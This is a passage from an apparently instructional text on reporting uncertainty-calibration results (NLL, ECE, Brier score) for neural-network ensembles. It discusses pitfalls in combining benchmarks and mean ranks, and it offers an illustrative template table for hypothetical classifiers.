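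Suteu and Şerban mostly compare across papers. They copied the baseline rows, which have no spreads, from an earlier paper that used the same training protocol, but reran two of them on CIFAR-100 because the copied values looked anomalous. Their own rows are means over three seeds, with standard deviations in an appendix. Copying the baselines saved a great deal of computing, but without their spreads, readers cannot calculate a standard error for most of the differences in the table. The table also has no row for a temperature-scaled single network, a serious omission in a paper about calibration.

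Another of their tables, like the CIFAR-100 results of Zhao and colleagues, seems to contain an outlier seed. It covers vision transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet, where an ensemble of small adapters added to one network had an ECE of 6.14% ± 9.21. If the ± is a standard deviation, two seeds near 0.8% and one near 16.8% would produce these figures. The NLL of 0.666 ± 0.124 is consistent with the same pattern, with two seeds near 0.594 and one near 0.809. The deep ensemble's NLL was 0.593, so the adapters may have matched it on two seeds and failed on the third, which the average in the table hides.

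### Combining benchmarks

Averaging the NLL column does not give readers the single answer they want from a table with several benchmarks. The table gives the values for the plain network and SNGP on the five benchmarks in Liu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Plain network | SNGP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.183 | 0.149 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.941 | 0.761 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet | 0.939 | 0.930 | 0.99 |
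| Chatbot requests | 3.559 | 1.218 | 0.34 |
| Genomics | 0.487 | 0.417 | 0.86 |

The average NLL falls from 1.22 to 0.70, but the chatbot benchmark accounts for 89% of the drop. A method could be worse on all four other benchmarks and still have the better average. The scale of NLL depends on the number of classes, how ambiguous the inputs are and, in this case, which sentences the researchers included.

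Ratios remove differences in scale between benchmarks, so their geometric mean is more informative than the average of the raw values. The geometric mean of the five ratios is 0.72, but it rises to 0.86 without the chatbot benchmark, so one benchmark still has a large effect. Ratios also understate progress where much of the loss is irreducible, since no classifier can bring the NLL below the minimum set by noise in the labels.

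ECE has the same range on every benchmark, but its upward bias depends on the size of the test set, so an average of ECEs across benchmarks mixes values with different amounts of bias.

Many papers avoid the question of scale by using mean ranks. They rank the methods on each benchmark and average the ranks, which discards the size of every difference. For example, when ranked by NLL on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, dropout is first, second and first, for a mean of 1.33. SNGP is second, first and second, for a mean of 1.67, and the plain network is always third. The NLLs of dropout and SNGP differ by 0.004, 0.001 and 0.011 on the three benchmarks, while both methods beat the plain network on CIFAR-100 by about 0.18. On that benchmark, the 0.001 gap between SNGP and dropout counts as one rank, and so does the 0.18 gap between dropout and the plain network.

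A mean rank also depends on which other methods are in the table. Suppose method M beats method N on two of three benchmarks, so their mean ranks are 1.33 and 1.67. Now add two methods that are worse than both on the first two benchmarks but fall between N and M on the third. M's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, with a mean of 2, while N's stay at 2, 2 and 1, with a mean of 1.67. N now has the better mean rank, although neither method's scores have changed.

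Another difficulty is that good methods now differ very little on CIFAR-10. Suteu and Şerban list four strong ensembles of Wide ResNets with accuracies from 95.8% to 96.2%, a difference of 40 images out of 10,000. Their NLLs run from 0.127 to 0.143, and their ECEs run from 0.006 to 0.013, not far above what a perfectly calibrated classifier would get by chance. On CIFAR-100, the same four methods have NLLs from 0.584 to 0.678, a range about six times as wide. CIFAR-10 can still be used to identify a bad method, as it was with BatchEnsemble, but it is a poor benchmark for ranking good ones. CIFAR-100 also leaves less room for improvement now, since a vision transformer pretrained on a larger image collection reaches about 93% accuracy on it.

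Which model looks best depends on the metric as well as the benchmark. Among the Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100, Suteu and Şerban's ensemble has the best accuracy (84.4%) and NLL (0.584) but an ECE of 5.1%. Their other version, made by briefly fine-tuning an existing network, has the best ECE (1.31%), with an accuracy of 80.2% and an NLL of 0.663. Ranking by ECE alone would favor the fine-tuned network, which makes about a quarter more classification errors than the ensemble.

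The safest approach is to report each benchmark separately, giving the difference from a temperature-scaled plain network with an interval. A paper can add a summary ratio if it also prints the individual ratios.

### A filled-in template

Classifiers A, B and C can illustrate a complete table. Suppose a researcher trains each design with ten seeds and tests every network on the same 10,000 images, and the average scores match the values in the earlier sections. The spreads are invented, but they are about as large as chance would produce. The table's notes come first.

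| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test data | 10,000 clean images in ten classes, the same for every row |
| Seeds | 10 per method; each changes the initial weights and the data order |
| Meaning of ± | Standard deviation across the 10 seeds |
| What the mean covers | Scores of single networks, not of an ensemble |
| Saved version | One per run, the epoch with the lowest validation NLL after temperature scaling; every column uses it |
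| Temperature | One per run, from 5,000 validation images that are in neither the training set nor the test set |
| NLL | Natural logarithm, straight from the logits, with no replacement of small probabilities |
| Brier score | Sum over the ten classes, from 0 to 2 |
| ECE | Top label, 15 equal-width bins |

The results follow, with the raw and temperature-scaled scores next to each other.

| Measure | A | B | C |
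|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.0% ± 0.2 | 90.0% ± 0.2 | 90.0% ± 0.2 |
| NLL, raw | 0.689 ± 0.014 | 0.545 ± 0.009 | 0.403 ± 0.007 |
| NLL, scaled | 0.545 ± 0.009 | 0.545 ± 0.009 | 0.403 ± 0.007 |
| Brier score, raw | 0.198 ± 0.004 | 0.189 ± 0.004 | 0.153 ± 0.002 |
| Brier score, scaled | 0.189 ± 0.004 | 0.189 ± 0.004 | 0.153 ± 0.002 |
| ECE, raw | 0.090 ± 0.002 | 0.002 ± 0.001 | 0.002 ± 0.001 |
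| ECE, scaled | 0.004 ± 0.002 | 0.004 ± 0.002 | 0.003 ± 0.002 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy, raw | +0.090 ± 0.002 | 0.000 ± 0.002 | 0.000 ± 0.002 |
| Fitted temperature | 1.55 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

Scaling raises the ECEs of B and C slightly, since the fitted temperature has some noise of its own.

The "±" covers only variation across seeds, so each comparison that the paper relies on also needs a line giving an interval over the test images. For B and C it would read: "Scaled NLL of C minus B: −0.142, paired 95% interval over test images −0.152 to −0.132." If the table also covers CIFAR-10-C, the notes should list the types and levels of corruption, and the scaled columns should use the temperature fitted on the clean validation images. Scores for individual seeds can go in an appendix or a data file, where readers can look for a run like the one that seems to have spoiled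 the adapter ensemble's average.
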